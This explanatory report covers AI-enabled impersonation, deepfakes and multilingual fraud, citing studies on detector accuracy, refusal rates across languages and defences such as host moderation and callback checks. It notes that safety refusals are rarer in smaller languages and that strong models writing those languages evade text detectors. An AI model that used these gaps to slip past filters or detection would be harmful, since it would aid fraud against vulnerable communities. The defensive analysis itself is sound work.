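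A comparison between two families of image models suggests that users adapt models partly to fill gaps in what the models can draw. Flux did worse than Stable Diffusion at drawing famous people by name, yet 29 percent of the Flux variants that Hawkins and colleagues examined depicted real people, compared with 7 percent of the Stable Diffusion variants. The researchers offer a different explanation, that Flux makes better images and is easier to adapt, but both explanations could be true.

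A fake sexual image can harm the person it depicts even if every viewer knows it is fake, as long as the person is recognizable. Raza cites a wave of such images in South Korea in 2024 that involved more than 500 schools and thousands of victims. Over 80 percent of the identified suspects were minors. Classmates already have photographs of one another, so it hardly matters whether the victims appeared in a model's pretraining data.

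### Writing for speakers of a smaller language or dialect

Some deceptions target a community without imitating a particular person. In 2025, the FBI warned about criminals who posed as American health insurers and Chinese police to target Chinese speakers in the United States. To do this with AI in a smaller language, a criminal would need a model that writes the language well, so the language's coverage in training data should matter more here than it does for faked faces or cloned voices.

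*Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (Macko, 2026) tested 16 open models in ten languages. The models wrote social media posts for and against six false stories. Every post was meant to be tailored to a platform such as Telegram, and some were also meant to be tailored to European conservatives or city dwellers. Three other AI models scored the tailoring from 0 to 3. English posts averaged 1.52, German 0.99 and Estonian 0.60. About a third of the posts in languages other than English and German contained irrelevant or garbled material, compared with 2 percent in English.

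The choice of model could matter more than the language. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open Google model, scored 1.91 in Estonian, better than the average model's score in English. Mistral Nemo scored 2.31 in English but only 0.32 in Estonian. A criminal needs only one good model, so the average across 16 models understates the risk to speakers of smaller languages.

Only AI models judged these texts, and they may be worse at Estonian. Tailored texts are also not necessarily more persuasive, since personalizing arguments added little to belief change in the experiments described earlier.

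Automatic detectors caught 75 percent of the English texts and 79 percent of the Estonian ones. For the larger Gemma 3 model, they caught 37 percent of the English texts and 79 percent of the Estonian ones. Better coverage may therefore help a strong model avoid detection as well as write better. But Macko had no comparable texts by people, so these figures don't show how often the detectors would have mistaken a person's Estonian writing for a model's.

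Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, measured that problem in Kazakh, using human passages that were online before ChatGPT's release. Of five popular detectors trained on English, one flagged 81.4 percent of these passages as AI-written. Another flagged none, but it also caught no AI text. When Ozaman reset the detectors to flag about 1 percent of human Kazakh writing, none caught more than 1.3 percent of the AI passages.

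A detector trained on Kazakh did far better. It caught at least 96.8 percent of passages from each international model, but only 63 percent from Sherkala and 47 percent from KazLLM, two Llama models that developers adapted to Kazakh. These two models are also small and tend to write short texts, so their Kazakh training may not be why the detector missed more of their passages. Still, a developer who improves a model's command of a small language might also make its output harder to detect.

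It is hard to tell how much of this is already happening. Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Speculation*, looked for AI text in social media posts that fact-checkers had examined. The share that their detectors flagged rose from 0.93 percent in 2021 to 1.85 percent in 2023, and was highest in Polish and French, at 4.7 and 4.2 percent. They conclude that at least 1.7 percent of the 2023 posts involved AI. That claim is too strong, because the same method wrongly flagged about 1 percent of human posts in one benchmark of social media text. The rise since 2021 is better evidence of AI use than the share in any one year. The differences between languages could come from the detectors as much as from real differences in AI use.

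Poor detection can outweigh poor writing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one fraudster sends 10,000 messages in English and another sends 10,000 in a smaller language. The English message deceives 8 percent of the people who see it, and the clumsier one deceives 3 percent. But filters stop 90 percent of the English messages and only 20 percent of the others. The number of people deceived is then

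English: 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.08 = 80

Smaller language: 10,000 × 0.80 × 0.03 = 240

The less convincing message deceives three times as many people as the English one. It would do more harm as long as it deceived more than 1 percent of those who saw it.

There may not be 10,000 people to write to in a small language. If the second fraudster could reach only 2,000, the messages would deceive 48 of them. That is fewer people than in English but a higher share of those contacted, 2.4 percent compared with 0.8 percent. The losses would barely change a national fraud total, but they could be serious for the community.

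### What each defence depends on

Removing people from the training data limits what a model can produce from a name alone. This mainly helps well-known people, because most private people are already missing from the data. It might stop a casual user who would type in a senator's name but wouldn't bother to adapt a model. Users can still supply their own photographs and recordings, or use models they have already downloaded.

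Refusing requests for named people works only if the system recognizes the name, and it probably won't recognize a pharmacist's. It may accept even a celebrity's photograph without a name, as ChatGPT usually did when Kramer and colleagues tried this. Hawkins and colleagues add that filters are often ineffective on open models, which people can run on their own computers. Refusals may also be rarer outside English. In Macko's tests, 19 percent of the English texts contained a safety message, compared with 5 percent of the Hungarian ones.

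Sites that host adapted models have more control. Half of the 2,804 people who had uploaded "Celebrity" models to Civitai had shared only one, so the other half supplied about 96 percent of the total. Banning repeat uploaders could therefore remove most of the public supply, at least until they opened new accounts. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest that sites require evidence of consent. They found no models designed for photorealistic images of minors, which Civitai prohibits, so a site can enforce such a rule.

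Checking a request through a second channel doesn't depend on the model's training data or on spotting flaws in a fake. A parent can hang up and ring the daughter's usual number, and a company can require staff to confirm large transfers with a colleague in person. None of the studies cited here measures how many losses such checks prevent, but one would probably have exposed the fake meeting at Arup. They work best when the person being impersonated is a private individual, whose relatives and colleagues already have a way to reach them. Few people can ring Elon Musk, so someone who sees his face in an advertisement would have to check the investment firm with a regulator instead. Speakers of a small language may also find that nobody at the office they need to call speaks it.

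Detectors depend heavily on the material their developers used to build and test them. Raza classified 389 papers on detection methods and found that 71 percent dealt with faked video of public figures. Another 28.5 percent dealt with audio, almost always recorded in advance, and none focused on live scam calls. Raza argues that researchers prepared for the wrong threat and should turn to harms against private people. That argument is strong for sexual images and phone calls but weaker for investment fraud, which causes most of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures and often uses famous faces to deceive ordinary people. Detecting fake celebrities would still be useful if platforms checked advertisements before showing them.

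A detector can also do well on text similar to its training data and worse on other text. *GenAI Content Detection Task 1* (Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which the organizers' own detectors were about 95 percent accurate on text similar to their training data but 75 percent on the final test. The drop was about the same in the English contest as in the multilingual one, so even English speakers can't rely on a published accuracy figure.

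Testing on local writing fixes part of this. When Ozaman used separate human passages to set the Kazakh detector's threshold for flagging text, the detector wrongly flagged 8 in every 1,000 human passages instead of 76. It still caught nearly 99 percent of the text from models whose output it was trained on. Short texts remain difficult to detect. Ozaman's final system caught 85 percent of full-length passages from those models but only 41 percent of 50-word excerpts, and many scam messages are shorter than that.

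No published test appears to show how well voice detectors handle unfamiliar accents. Staněk and colleagues found that most datasets for building these detectors don't record speakers' accents. Phone calls add another difficulty because, as Raza notes, compression and lost data distort the traces that detectors look for. A phone company could follow Ozaman's approach by collecting genuine calls from, say, Nigerian and Scottish customers who agreed to take part, and setting the detector so that it rarely flagged those calls. It could then clone the same customers' voices and count how many clones the detector caught over an ordinary phone line. If the detector weren't first set using genuine calls, customers with less common accents might get so many false warnings that they ignored a real one.
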